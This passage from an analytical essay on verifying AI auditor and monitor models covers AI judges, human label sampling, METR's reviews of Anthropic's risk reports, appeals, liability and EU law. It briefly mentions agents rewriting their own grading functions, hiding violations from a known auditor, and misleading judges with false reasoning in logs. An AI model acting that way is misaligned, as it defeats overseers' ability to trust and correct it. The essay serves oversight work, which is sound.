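*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes that people review cases where several AI judges disagree, which makes good use of scarce reviewers. The four small models in the study needed supervision. On 49 compliance cases, they agreed with human labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions could lower agreement by up to 25 percentage points. But unanimous verdicts can also be wrong, as Kohli's panel showed, so reviewers would still need to check a random sample of cases.

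Another way to save labour is to have an AI judge label many cases, have people label a few of the same ones, and use the differences to correct the judge's results. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller.

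This is a serious obstacle to auditing the most advanced models, since a better judge may not exist. But the proof concerns measurements of how often a model answers correctly, and some violations are much easier to recognise than to avoid or invent. For example, a fairly weak auditor can notice that an agent has rewritten its own grading function. In such cases the judge may be more accurate at its task than the agent is at its own, and people could need fewer than half as many labels.

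Human labels contain errors too. If reviewers recognise only half of the violations they read, finding none in a sample of 300 unflagged runs puts the violation rate below 2%, not 1%. Reviewers also can't sample runs that the system never recorded.

### Outside review

The checks described so far require access to the enforcer and its records, which the developer usually controls. An outside reviewer can ask whether the developer ran those checks properly and whether the results support the developer's conclusions.

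Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if these claims were wrong. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in the previous report.

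METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk if one existed. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

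A finding of low risk that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. A reader who saw only the word "low" in both documents would think that METR had endorsed Anthropic's safeguards.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so METR could not check whether that version described the monitoring accurately. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic removed nothing and none of their conclusions changed, which makes it harder to argue that it softened this particular review.

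METR has since gained more access. Writing for a Japanese news site, 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff can now use Anthropic's internal tools almost as its own risk team does, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

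Although the reviewer had better access, the public could not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a company speeds up its research, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where they can't examine the evidence.

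*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, which the company has since partly addressed.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for outside verification in the usual sense. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify or disprove. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements, but a reviewer of an AI risk report often has to judge whether an argument is convincing, and another competent reviewer might disagree.

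This objection is strongest for broad claims about future risk. Reviewers can already check narrower claims, such as whether a monitor receives every log or what share of planted violations reaches a person. Their findings can be out of date within a week, because the developer may change the model or the monitor. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. That would require repeated reviews by specialists, whom few organisations can supply.

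### Contesting a finding

Unlike the other checks, an appeal relies on the accused, who has a reason to look for the enforcer's mistakes and often has information the enforcer lacked. But appeals by the accused reveal only false alarms. A developer whose agent got away with a violation will not complain, so misses will be found only if victims, employees or competitors can ask for a case to be reopened.

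A low number of appeals is poor evidence that an enforcer is accurate. Suppose it imposes 1,000 sanctions, 50 people appeal and 30 of them win. The share of sanctions that were mistaken could be higher than 3%, because many people with good arguments never reply, as the tax and welfare cases show. The 60% success rate among appeals can't be applied to all the sanctions either, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

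When someone wins an appeal, the operator should check whether the auditor made the same mistake in other cases, which the Australian government failed to do with its welfare debts. Correcting those cases is easier with an AI auditor, because the operator can fix the rule and rerun the auditor on every affected log. The operator should then repeat the known-violation tests, since a change that removes false alarms can also cause the auditor to miss real violations.

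The right to contest a finding depends on who imposes the sanction. If a developer's monitor stops a customer's agent, the customer's remedy comes mostly from the contract and whatever appeal the product offers. A model provider that faces a fine under the EU's AI Act has much more protection. The European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing the fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. These rights would still apply if an auditor model had supplied the evidence.

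Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score could count as such a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. An organisation therefore cannot easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the auditor recommends. But only individuals have these rights, so a company cannot use them to contest a verdict against its AI agent.

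Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand a high-risk AI system's limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits, but not the general task of checking other AI systems. An auditor model would therefore fall under Article 14 only in certain settings, for example if it also evaluated the employees who use the agents. Article 14's requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but Dussert reported in May that lawmakers were postponing them until 2 December 2027, with formal adoption still pending.

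EU rules for online platforms offer a better model for ordinary users of AI agents. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a user's content or suspends an account must have a free complaints procedure, and it may not decide complaints by automated means alone. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not normally have to cover the platform's costs. Similar rules for agents stopped by a monitor would give developers a reason to reduce false alarms, and a small business would not have to pay to prove that an alarm was false.

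Brundage and colleagues recommend giving audited companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without giving them undue influence over the conclusions. An auditor model could do this by following Krishnan's rule of changing a verdict only on new evidence.

### Who pays for a wrong finding

The person or company harmed by an enforcer's mistake often bears the financial loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make manufacturers liable for defective software sold from 9 December 2026, even if they were not careless, but it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A firm that loses a day's work because a monitor stopped its agent would have to rely on its contract, which may limit what it can claim, or on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI,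 but withdrew it in 2025.

Governments can be liable for their automated enforcement. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages for violations of their right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million, about nine years after the first false accusations.

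Liability is harder to settle for missed violations, because the victim may not know that an auditor was involved. Someone whose data an agent leaked would probably sue the company that used the agent. That company might then recover money from the auditor's operator, depending on their contract and whether the operator had been negligent. An operator that had never tested its auditor on planted violations would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

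An operator that is liable for every false alarm but never for a miss can save money by raising the threshold until the auditor flags almost nothing, while one that is liable only for misses will flag too much. Outside reviewers also need some protection, because the threat of a lawsuit could discourage them from publishing a harsh finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, designed so that injured people still have someone to sue.

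### Matching checks to failures

In the table, "evidence" means that an experiment or a real case, sometimes from another field, supports the match. "Reasoned" means that only argument supports it.

| Failure | Known-violation tests | Random human checks | Outside review | Appeal and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms and misses | Evidence: the saboteur trial exposed two misses | Evidence: random tax audits find errors in returns that normal selection would skip | Evidence: a regulator's question exposed a trading alert that could not fire | Evidence for false alarms: tribunals rejected Australian welfare debts. No help with most misses |
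| Errors shared with the audited model | Reasoned: works only if testers think of the shared mistake | Evidence: human labels exposed mistakes in the unanimous verdicts of nine judges | Reasoned: works best if reviewers use different methods | Reasoned: can expose shared false alarms but not shared misses |
| Accepting the audited model's account | Evidence: false reasoning added to agents' logs misled AI judges | Reasoned: people have to compare the account with the actions | Evidence: METR traced messages and found that OpenAI's first transcripts were incomplete | Some evidence of harm: in a small experiment, replies talked auditors out of correct findings |
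| Influence by the developer | Reasoned: an outsider has to plant the cases | Evidence: back-checks in Gujarat exposed false pollution readings | Some evidence: METR published criticism of Anthropic, which could redact it | Reasoned: little help, because a developer will not contest a favourable finding |
| Adaptation to a known auditor | Reasoned: the cases have to change and stay out of training | Reasoned: an agent cannot predict which runs people will read, but may hide violations from them too | Evidence: independent road tests exposed Volkswagen's software | Reasoned: little help, and detailed explanations may teach developers what to avoid |
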